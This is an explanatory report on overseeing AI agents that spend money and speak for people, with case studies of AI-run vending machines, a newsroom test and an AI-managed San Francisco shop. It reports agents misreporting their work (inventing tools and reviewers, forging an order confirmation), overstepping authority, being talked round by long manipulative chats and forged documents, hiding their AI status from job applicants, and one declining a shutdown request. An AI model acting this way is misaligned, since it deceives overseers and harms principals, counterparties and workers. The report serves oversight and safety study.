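# Oversight of AI agents that buy, sell and deal with the public

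## How an AI agent comes to spend money and speak for someone

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal as well as produce text. A chatbot can list ideas for a birthday present, while an agent with a web browser and a bank card can also order one. A transacting agent is an AI agent that spends money, makes promises or speaks publicly on someone else's behalf.

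Most such products are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, 24 of which had launched or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 or 2025. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent for phones that can send email, book travel and negotiate for its user, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Staufer and colleagues included a system in their index only if it worked with little supervision, pursued a broad goal by breaking it into steps, changed things outside the conversation and coped with vague instructions. They turned some of these criteria into simple tests. For instance, a system had to use a tool at least three times without step-by-step direction, and be able to write to a computer as well as read from it.

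### The parts of a transacting agent

The goal is stated in ordinary language and usually leaves most of the job unspecified. The model reads it and produces text. The scaffolding, which engineers often call the harness, is the set of prompts, memory, tools and procedures around the model that let it do a job. Some of the model's text consists of commands, such as to open a page or press a button. The scaffolding carries out each command and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the job ends or something stops it. The model cannot pay for anything unless the scaffolding includes a payment tool.

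An AI agent spends money through an account or a card. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet built by the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number and hides the real one. Meta also keeps passwords and payment details in a store that Muse can use without exposing them to the model. An agent speaks for someone in much the same way, by writing from an account in that person's name, and the recipient has little reason to think that anyone else wrote the message.

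The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The deployer, which may be the principal or a company serving the principal, starts the agent and gives it its tools and accounts. The counterparty is the person, business or other agent on the other side of a sale, message or agreement. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds the firms that train the models and the firms that supply the tools. It assigns each of them responsibility for the layer it controls, and some responsibility to users, because the damage from a failure grows with the access they have granted.

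### A $40 present, from instruction to delivery

Suppose Nadia types this request to her AI agent: "Get my brother Tom a birthday present for up to $40. He has started baking bread. It should reach him by Friday." Nadia is the principal, the company running her agent is the deployer, and the shop the agent buys from will be the counterparty. Tom's only part in the arrangement is to receive the parcel.

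Nadia can first control the purchase when she connects her accounts, before she types anything. The authority she gives the agent, called its delegation, covers what it may do, how much it may spend, whom it may deal with and for how long. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property and agency law, argues that a valid delegation is explicit, granular, specific to a task and revocable. Nadia could let the agent read her email to find Tom's address without letting it send any, and she could have the permission expire on Friday. Muse lets users limit permissions to a single task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But Jordan Mauriello, a technology executive quoted in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, expects users to broaden permissions to solve one problem and then forget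 to restrict them again.

The $40 limit can be written into the model's instructions, as a request the model will probably honour, or set on the card, where the payment system enforces it regardless of what the model writes. The request is fairly dependable. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested sixteen models on simulated shopping decisions. When an otherwise attractive item cost 20% more than the user's stated ceiling, the models went ahead with the purchase in 0.4% of cases. Price hardly mattered below the ceiling. With neutral or permissive instructions, the models went ahead in 91 to 99% of cases, whether the item cost an eighth of the limit or nine-tenths of it.

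A budget keeps an agent from overspending but controls little else. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a shopper who asks for a holiday under $3,000. The agent can still choose the airline, accept a nonrefundable fare and add insurance without asking again. Nadia's agent could likewise spend her $40 on something that Tom cannot return.

Shimizu and colleagues describe a shopping agent's path as a ladder: recommend, shortlist, cart, checkout, purchase. In the first two steps the agent only advises. From the cart onwards it acts inside the transaction. Suppose Muse chooses a proofing basket for $34 plus $5 delivery and fills in Tom's address. Nadia can watch, redirect it or take over the browser herself. She can also tell it to stop, but only before the payment goes through, which takes moments. She may well have closed the app by then, since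 Muse keeps working after its user has left. For that reason, some deployers add a supervisor agent, a second AI agent that approves, directs or checks the first. Muse's supervisor, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet.

The most obvious place for a person to step in is just before payment. Every purchase by Muse has an approval step, where the agent must wait for someone to agree, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Most people seem to want this. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase alone. In their own study, fifteen people played the part of the shopper. Even when the item suited the shopper, the product information was complete, the price was normal and returns were allowed, participants withheld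 permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgments. In nearly all of those 37, they asked for a confirmation first.

But how well an approval step works depends on what the person is shown and how carefully they read it. If Nadia's screen shows the basket and the price but leaves out "final sale", she agrees to a term she has not seen. If it is her fifteenth request of the day, she may not read it at all. Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios that people who must approve every small action start to approve reflexively.

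After payment, Nadia has to try to undo the purchase. She may have a short time to cancel before the shop dispatches the parcel. Later she can ask for a refund, or ask her card company for a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment through the card network after a dispute. She will need an audit trail, a record of what the agent was told, what it did and who approved it. Finally, she can correct the agent's settings or cut off its access. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* passes on similar advice to contact the bank quickly, dispute the charge in writing, revoke the agent's access and keep screenshots. All of these remedies depend on Nadia noticing the mistake, which she might not do if a present goes straight to someone else's flat.

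### Why a wrong purchase differs from a wrong answer

Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on what they write, whereas agents can cause it directly. If a chatbot suggests a foolish present, nothing happens until Nadia follows the suggestion. Her reading of the answer is a safeguard that nobody had to design, and an agent that completes the purchase itself removes it.

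Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. A shop may refuse returns, and information is even harder to recover than money. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), notes that a user can withdraw an agent's access to a credit card but cannot take back the transaction history it has already read. In the simulation by Shimizu and colleagues, how often models held back from an irreversible purchase depended heavily on how the user phrased the standing instruction. Models told to buy only if certain held back from 92% of final-sale clothing purchases, compared with 17% when told to just buy the best match. For nonrefundable hotel rooms, the figures were 81% and 10%.

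A purchase also binds the principal. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that, under US rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a consumer is presumed to have authorised a payment if she gave an agent her credentials, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. Retailers can put the same rule in their contracts. Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* reports that Target treats purchases by an authorised shopping agent as the customer's own, though its usual returns policy still applies.

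Some of the people affected never agreed to deal with an AI. Tom did not choose to have his address pass through one. The shop's staff may think they are writing to Nadia when they answer the agent's questions, because most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined do not by default disclose to third parties that they are AI.

### Who bears the harm

The person an agent acts for can lose money. Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a technology start-up in San Francisco, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It secured one for $30,000, which was more than he could afford (CBS News, *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*).

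The other party to a deal can lose too, sometimes because of a remedy meant for the person or company the agent acts for. According to Mondaq, when a cardholder successfully disputes an order, the merchant in practice pays for it. The other party can also lose time. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address* reports that after Muse arranged a keyboard sale without its user's knowledge, the buyer waited outside the user's building and then left a negative rating.

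That rating damages a reputation. The damage is harder to value than a lost $40, and no card network can reverse it. If Nadia's agent wrote rudely to the shop or pestered Tom's friends for ideas, they would think worse of Nadia.

Outsiders are people who are affected by an agent but are not party to any agreement about it. An agent that reads Nadia's inbox also reads what her friends and relatives wrote to her. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech makes this point in the Los Angeles Times. A refund to Nadia doesn't help these people. They have no settings to change and often can't find out that an agent was involved.

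### Lack of skill, deception and excess of authority

Nadia's agent could send Tom the wrong thing because it is not good enough at the job. It might misread the dimensions or miss the Friday deadline. The sensible safeguards are testing, a better model, easier tasks and a generous returns policy. An approval step helps only if the mistake is visible on the screen.

A capable agent can also be deceived. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow someone other than its principal. It works because the web page and Nadia's instruction both reach the model as text, with no firm boundary between what to obey and what only to read. Ordinary fraud can work too. Bretton Auerbach, a start-up founder, described to CBS News a phishing site with an instruction in large type for the agent to paste in the card number. More careful wording from Nadia is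 a weak defence. Restricting what the agent can reach and what it can give away helps more, through one-time cards, hidden passwords or a list of permitted sellers. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying only on detecting attacks, and recommends limits outside the model's reasoning that no text can override.

An agent can also understand the job, meet no fraudster, and still do more than Nadia allowed. Greater skill does not prevent this. When Shimizu and colleagues removed the product information that mattered to the shopper or made it unclear, many models bought anyway, and in 60% of those purchases the buying model had itself correctly marked the evidence as missing or conflicting. The safeguards against this are a narrower delegation, hard limits, approval steps and a check by something other than the agent. A separate, cheaper model that judged only whether the product information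 answered the shopper's concern caught all of these purchases, but the test was partly circular because the researchers had created the gaps that model looked for.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction between skill and conduct in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, set aside complaints that an agent could not do something, and sorted the remaining 6,623 reported failures by type. In 7.5% of these the agent did work outside the task, in 4.2% it took consequential steps without asking, and in another 10.3% it reported actions it had never carried out. Such misreporting undermines every remedy that comes after the act, which is a good reason to build the audit trail from the scaffolding's logs and not from the agent's summary of its work.

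In real cases, it is not always clear whether an agent misread its user or did something the user had not allowed. Heyneman's agent may have done either, and one would need his exact words to tell which. The founder of the company behind the agent told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions.

### What kind of evidence there is

Staged experiments are the most closely documented cases. In the best known, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI shopkeeper in the company's office lost money while employees goaded it into selling at a loss. The employees knew they were dealing with an AI, had no livelihood at stake, and played pranks that few paying customers would bother with. The kinds of mistakes the agent made are therefore a better guide to what would happen in an ordinary shop than the size of its losses, which is a poor one.

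Public deployments involve strangers and real money. But newspapers tend to report on them one at a time, when something has failed, and nobody publishes how many sales went smoothly.

Self-reported incidents come from companies and from users. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had collected 44 cases by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. Mint also describes disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about their own models. A company can disclose only what it has detected, and it chooses the wording. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, and only 36 could recall a specific failure of this kind unprompted. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Participants also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so reports probably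 undercount the cases that matter most. Most of the Reddit posts came from communities about coding or running models at home rather than shopping.

Researchers can isolate a cause in a simulation by changing one circumstance at a time, which they can't do with newspaper stories. But in the study by Shimizu and colleagues, no money changed hands, and the people who set the standard were playing a role. Those people agreed with one another only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore claim to show only the direction of each factor's effect, not how often agents overreach in real shops.

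Companies' descriptions of their own safeguards, including Meta's description of those in Muse, are evidence of what the designers intended. There are few published tests of whether such safeguards work. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in for the 30 agents they studied, and only four of the agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself.

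## An office shop where a person places the orders

In Project Vend, an AI agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent used the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop was a fridge with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic set up the project with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems and had already tested models on a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. Claudius was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

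Claudius could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on the messaging service Slack and change prices at the checkout. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and for asking Andon Labs, which charged by the hour, to restock the fridge. But the tool could not send real email. Anthropic explains that Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model.

Claudius did not hold the shop's money either. Customers paid by card, and the agent saw the takings as a bank balance that existed only in Andon Labs' database, co-founder Axel Backlund explained in *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. So Claudius chose what to buy, and a person bought it. Backlund said his team was very lenient and generally bought what the agent chose, but would refuse something like a $6,000 titanium cube.

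### Losses on the selling side

The shop still lost money over its first month or so, in spring 2025, and its steepest loss came from a badly chosen price. An employee asked, not very seriously, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and soon nearly everyone wanted one. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and offered them for less than it had paid. Cube sales on one day in April cut the shop's net worth by 17%, according to Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude?*. The people filling the order had no obvious reason to refuse it, because tungsten cubes are a good purchase if the shop charges enough for them, and Claudius could set that price without asking anyone.

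Discounts caused similar trouble. Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, used the codes to bring down prices it had already quoted, and got some items free, including a tungsten cube. Lewis-Kraus reports that Claudius also accepted codes employees had made up. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but was offering them again within days. For a time it also told customers to send their payments to a nonexistent account on the payment app Venmo. A check on outgoing orders does not catch improper discounts or wrong payment instructions.

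Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. A chatbot usually serves the person typing to it, but in a shop that person is a customer who wants a lower price, and the people the agent works for, who want a profit, are not in the conversation. Over-helpfulness doesn't explain all of Claudius's mistakes, though. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. A shopkeeper that was just too eager to please would have ordered it. Claudius also turned down requests for dangerous goods, so it could refuse customers when a request looked harmful, but a request for a discount did not look harmful.

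Other models gave in to customers too. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of several AI and technology companies and had tried six models in them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes all the agents as very sycophantic, going to great lengths to please customers. None had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. A customer used it to buy $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000. Much of that loss seems to have been avoided, because someone questioned the finances and the agent, after asking Andon Labs for advice, cancelled the happy-hour orders, though paying customers outside these offices might have objected more to the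 cancellation.

### What the person at the checkout caught

The human check did stop some schemes. At one company, the agent received only the names of Slack users, so some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody bought the laptops, because a person still had to make the final purchase. In another case, a customer claimed to have $1 million to spend on new language-processing algorithms, and the agent wrote an email asking a laboratory at MIT to license some. A reviewer at Andon Labs stopped the email. Both mistakes were easy to spot because a snack shop had no reason to place such an order or send such a message. When asked where he would put human reviewers if he had only one or two, Backlund chose outgoing email first.

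The balance in the database also worked as a crude spending limit. His co-founder, Lukas Petersson, described an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each with roughly $1,600 in its account. The system rejected the order, so the agent bought three and kept about $100. The limit kept the agent from spending more than it had, but did not make it careful with the money it could spend. A budget had likewise failed to make the shopping models that Shimizu and colleagues tested more careful.

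Staff could not rely on the agents to describe the controls accurately. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it had a tool for filling an Amazon cart, which paused at the last page so a person could click the button. No such tool existed. When the employee challenged this, the agent gave a name for the tool and a list of its inputs. Another agent, running on a smaller OpenAI model, invented a four-person team that reviewed every price change. Backlund also recalled an agent that claimed to have placed an order and, when his team asked for proof, emailed itself a fake order confirmation and forwarded it to them. Andon Labs finds it hard to tell whether such cases are lies, because an agent may also state something false after losing track of what it has done, but the difference hardly matters to an overseer.

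### The episode of 31 March

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking company. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

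The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Petersson recalled that someone asked whether this was an April Fool's joke, and the agent took up the idea. It wrote notes of a fictitious meeting with security at which it learned that, as a prank, someone had altered it to think it was human. After giving employees this explanation, it went back to selling snacks.

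Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or what ended it. Backlund linked its start to his own curt replies on Slack, which Claudius had criticised as unprofessional. The set-up also misled Claudius in places. For example, it was using Slack, but its instructions described the channel as email.

No money went missing, but the episode matters for agents that speak for a business. Claudius tried to break off a working relationship over a conversation that never happened, and it promised customers a visit it could not make. Its email tool was fake, so the damage stayed inside the experiment. An agent with a working account could have sent the same messages to a real supplier, and a spending limit would not have stopped it.

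### Checklists and cost data

Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, for the second phase, which it described in December 2025. It did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation. Most of the changes were to the scaffolding. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers' prices and delivery times. It could also create payment links, so that customers paid before the shop ordered anything. Anthropic still withheld a payment interface so that Claudius would always check with a person before buying.

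The business improved. It opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products at once, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Under its new instructions, it had to check both with its research tools before replying. Anthropic counts this simple procedure among the most effective changes. Customers got higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic.

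The checklist should work because Claudius had often lacked the relevant number when it made an offer, and the checklist supplied it. It's harder for a customer to talk an agent into a generous offer when the agent has just looked up the supplier's price. The procedure also requires little judgement. Claudius only had to look something up, which it could already do reasonably well in the first phase, when it quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk. It did not have to decide whether a customer was taking advantage of it, which it was bad at.

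However, the procedure was still only an instruction, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the checkout would have blocked a price below cost. A software block would have stopped the shop from selling the tungsten cubes at a loss, whatever anyone wrote on Slack, but it would also have made it harder to clear old stock.

The checklist's effect is also hard to isolate. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the prompts over the same period, and says there was no clean break between the phases. Employees were also growing tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which may account for some of the profit.

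### Seymour Cash

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel the two agents shared. In one message, Seymour wrote that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. Anthropic wanted Seymour to put pressure on Claudius to perform, and to stop it from handing out discounts and free items.

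After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The shop could easily be worse off from this exchange, since a 20% discount on a $10 item costs it $2, while a full refund costs it $10 and perhaps the item as well. Anthropic does not give the dollar totals, so nobody outside can tell whether Seymour's arrival reduced the amount given away or just changed its form. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money in spite of Seymour.

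Seymour denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many, a denial rate of about 11%. Most of the requests might have been sensible, since a shop should, for example, refund a customer whose order never came, so the high approval rate does not prove that Seymour was careless. But they were all requests to give something up, and Claudius had a record of giving away too much.

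Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model. Suppose each agent, judging alone, would accept one in ten of the bad deals that customers propose. If their mistakes were unrelated, only one bad deal in a hundred would get past both. But if they share a model, Seymour is likely to accept the same bad deals as Claudius. In the worst case, Seymour approves every bad deal that Claudius accepts, so one in ten still goes through and the second agent adds only delay and computing costs.

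Seymour's position probably made this worse. Seymour heard about customers largely through Claudius, which had already taken the customer's side. It was also supposed to raise sales and keep up morale while controlling spending, and an agent with a sales target has some reason to approve a generous deal.

This explanation came after the event, and Anthropic reports no comparison with a supervisor built on a different model, so the shared model could matter less than the vague job. The checking model in Shimizu and colleagues' simulation, for instance, had only one narrow question to answer. The results from Anthropic's other new agent, Clothius, also suggest that a clear role helps. Clothius designed and ordered custom clothing and gifts, leaving Claudius to concentrate on food and drink, and many of Clothius's products made a decent profit. Even some of the tungsten cubes made money, partly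 because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and no longer had to send them out for engraving.

Having two agents talk to each other also caused a problem that neither had alone. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Seymour had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs saw the same escalation in its deployments, where agents used more extravagant language with one another than with customers. Once, when the staff who processed refunds by hand did not respond to customers' requests for a while, a chief-executive agent filled its notes with declarations of a nuclear payment apocalypse and created a string of meaningless tasks. According to Andon Labs, agents in this state stopped using their tools efficiently in extreme cases. Stricter prompts eventually stopped most of Seymour's rambling. An agent that has to wait for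 a person still needs to be given something sensible to do when nobody answers.

Andon Labs uses other agents as monitors. They read short, overlapping stretches of the shopkeepers' messages and alert staff to obvious misconduct but, unlike Seymour, do not approve deals. Because they see so little at a time, they often cannot tell whether a shopkeeper is telling the truth, so Andon Labs also has a reasoning model examine much longer stretches of the record afterwards. Petersson said the company had also begun to experiment with stronger measures, including a trusted model that edits an agent's reply before anyone sees it.

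### Contracts, jobs and elections

Some of the second phase's failures concerned what Claudius was allowed to agree to. A product engineer asked whether it would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour proposed terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January, and he and the shop would settle the difference between the market price and 65 cents. The shop would have been betting on the price of onions, and the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans this kind of contract in the United States. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law.

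Here the approval process worked as designed. Claudius's manager reviewed the deal and supported it. The person who placed orders could not have helped, because the shop would never have bought any onions under these terms, so there would have been no order to place.

Claudius made the job offer after an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. It first proposed to message them and demand payment, although it did not know who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied that the offer would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway.

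Claudius also lost control of a vote to name that chief executive. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the company had voted for the name, and Claudius accepted this. The colleague then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected to run the business. The people overseeing the experiment had to take the post back and give it to Seymour. Petersson described a similar vote in which a customer claimed to speak for all 164,000 Apple employees, and the agent added 164,000 votes.

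In each of these cases, Claudius accepted a claim about authority, whether somebody else's or its own, without checking it. An ordinary company records who has authority somewhere that customers cannot edit, such as a payroll system or a list of people who can sign contracts. The first-phase instructions that Anthropic published gave Claudius a goal and some facts about the machine, but included almost nothing about which promises it could make. A better model might have known about onion futures, but it could not have worked out from general knowledge whether this shop had given it the power to hire. Somebody has to write that down and, preferably, make the system check it.

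### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had mostly stopped trying to trick Claudius, so the company lent the agent to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The reporters tested versions of both set-ups in a place Anthropic did not control.

Claudius started with $1,000, according to *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, Wilkins's Futurism article summarizing the newspaper's test. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 on an order without approval. Early on, it told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

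Then the newspaper let about 70 journalists into the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged some 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour economic experiment in which everything was free. Another employee convinced it that charging for goods was against company policy, and prices fell to zero. Reporters also got it to order bottles of wine, a live fish and the PlayStation. It bought the console for "marketing purposes", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved that order or the limit did not apply to it, but it is unclear from either account which happened.

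Seymour intervened and ended the free promotion. Long replied with forged documents in which the company's board suspended Seymour's powers and halted all profit-making. Wilkins writes that Seymour resisted for a while before giving in, whereas The Decoder reports that both agents accepted the papers without question. In both accounts, everything became free again. The newspaper ended the test after three weeks, with the shop about $1,000 in the red.

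The reporters succeeded through patience more than technical skill. In earlier deployments, Backlund had noticed that agents usually resisted a trick that took one or two messages but always came to accept a story built up over ten or more. This is probably because the model works from all the text in front of it. After 140 messages, much of that text is the customer's version of events, and only a small part is the original instructions. The Decoder likewise suggests that long chat histories overloaded Claudius and made it lose track of its rules. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped, but a shop is not well protected if it relies on a friendly customer to do this.

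The forged papers also show a weakness in having one agent supervise another through the same channels that customers use. Seymour could overrule Claudius, but Long could undermine Seymour's authority with a document because nothing outside the conversation established who was on the board. A supervisor running on a completely different model might have believed the papers too. A fixed rule that only a named person at Anthropic could suspend Seymour would have been easy to add and would not have depended on how convincing the papers looked.

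### How far playful colleagues can test a shop

At every deployment, Andon Labs' staff saw several attempts a day to fool the agent. These attempts exposed weaknesses quickly and cheaply, but the company accepts that they also made the trials less realistic. Its founders differ somewhat on how much. Petersson thinks that if an agent ran an ordinary vending machine without anyone knowing, the simulation would be a better guide than the trials in AI companies' offices. Backlund expects people to play with any agent they can chat to. Both could be right about different shops, since the danger seems greatest where customers can write to the agent at length and much smaller where they only press a button for a drink.

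Pranks reveal weaknesses that a fraudster could also exploit, but they don't show how often anyone would. They may also make the agents look safer than they are in one respect, because the colleagues who played tricks also intervened. Someone told Claudius about the onion law, and someone else told it that it could not hire anyone. A real counterparty who had just won a good contract would have kept quiet. Anthropic acknowledges that its agents needed a lot of human support, some of it to get them out of trouble with customers, but does not estimate what that support cost.

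More recent claims are much more positive. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Petersson said in June 2026 that the vending machine had become almost boring within six months of starting, and that he doubted humans could now do much better. He offered no accounts to support this, and his company's business depends on such agents. The company has since put agents in charge of a shop and a café.

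The same article describes a small but more informative test. Before a conference, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to make Vendo, an Andon Labs agent assigned to buy supplies for attendees, misbehave. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana. It also rejected an editor's forged letter on hotel notepaper, which named senior Fortune staff and presented the request as official. A single letter is a weaker attack than 140 messages, but the Journal's agents had accepted forged documents only months earlier.

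Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. That was arguably the right answer if the journalist had no authority over it. Whoever is responsible for such an agent therefore needs a way to switch it off outside the chat.

Dozens of requests arrived at once, and Vendo lost track of several orders. It recorded items as bought when it had not ordered them, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived barely in time. A person approving purchases would not have noticed the problem until that night, because the missing orders had never reached the approval step.

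## A store and a café where the agent holds the card

In Anthropic's office, a person paid for whatever Claudius chose to buy. Andon Labs dropped that arrangement in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave Luna, the agent that runs the shop, a corporate card and $100,000, and told it to make a profit. Luna also has access to the internet, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. According to Observer, the lab rents the premises for $7,500 a month on a three-year lease. The lab started Luna on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and has since moved it to newer models.

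Luna wrote in Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, 13 days after the opening, that it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards that week, agreed to sell artists' work on consignment and changed the staff's hours, all without anyone's approval. It said it took broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board", apparently its name for the people at the lab. An agent's description of its own controls is weak evidence, since Andon Labs' vending agents had made up tools and reviewers. But Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* also reports that the lab gave Luna authority over stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and hiring.

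The lab monitors Luna instead of approving its actions in advance. Software continuously compares Luna's actions with its standing instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Staff can then step in through Slack. Luna can work much faster this way, but a payment may go through before anyone reads the alert.

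### Interviews with the camera off

Luna advertised for shop staff on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist. It held about 20 interviews over Google Meet, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes, and turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience.

Luna did not tell some applicants that they were talking to an AI, and Backlund told Observer that it sometimes chose not to. When one applicant apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Luna told a lab employee that saying so at the start "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Applicants who would turn down an AI manager need to know before accepting the job, even if telling them may confuse or deter some candidates.

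Luna initially hired two full-time workers, according to Observer. It found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It also arranged rubbish collection and a burglar alarm.

OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI incident database entry that draws on an NBC News story, lists false statements by Luna about its own actions, surveillance of workers and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. The surveillance results partly from giving the job to software. Luna can't walk around the shop, so it depends on photographs it asks the staff to send and on cameras, which show people as well as shelves.

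Luna forgot to arrange staff for the shop's opening, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. Luna also scheduled too few people for busy weekends, until the lab's team discussed the problem with it. The shop's stock included the word game Bananagrams, several books about the dangers of AI, a history of the atomic bomb and far too many kinds of scented candle. A new human shopkeeper might make the same mistakes.

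### Whether $500 a day would keep the shop open

By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life, though Sources describes a similar sum as money Luna had spent. The two differ if some of the money bought stock the shop could still sell. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even.

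Rent comes to about $250 a day. The opening hours on Andon Market's website add up to 56 a week, an average of eight a day. If one worker is on duty throughout and earns $22 to $24 an hour, wages add $176 to $192, bringing the total to between $426 and $442 a day. Takings of $500 would leave $58 to $74 to cover the goods sold, electricity, insurance, payroll taxes and the cost of running Luna. To break even, the shop would have to buy its goods for no more than about 15% of their selling price.

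Gift shops can't usually buy stock that cheaply. If goods cost half of what customers pay for them, the shop must sell $850 to $880 worth a day to cover rent and one wage. The $500 is therefore too low to be total sales, but it is plausible as the amount left after paying suppliers.

Later that spring, Luna estimated operating costs of roughly $14,300 a month and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. The costs come to about $475 a day, close to the earlier $500, so Luna had probably reached that figure by adding up its bills. The revenue comes to about $200 to $265 a day, enough to cover the rent and little else.

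The bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. That is about $7,800 a month, in line with the gap between Luna's costs and revenue, although some of the money must have been spent on setting up the shop. At that rate, the remaining money would run out in about eight months, well before the lease ends.

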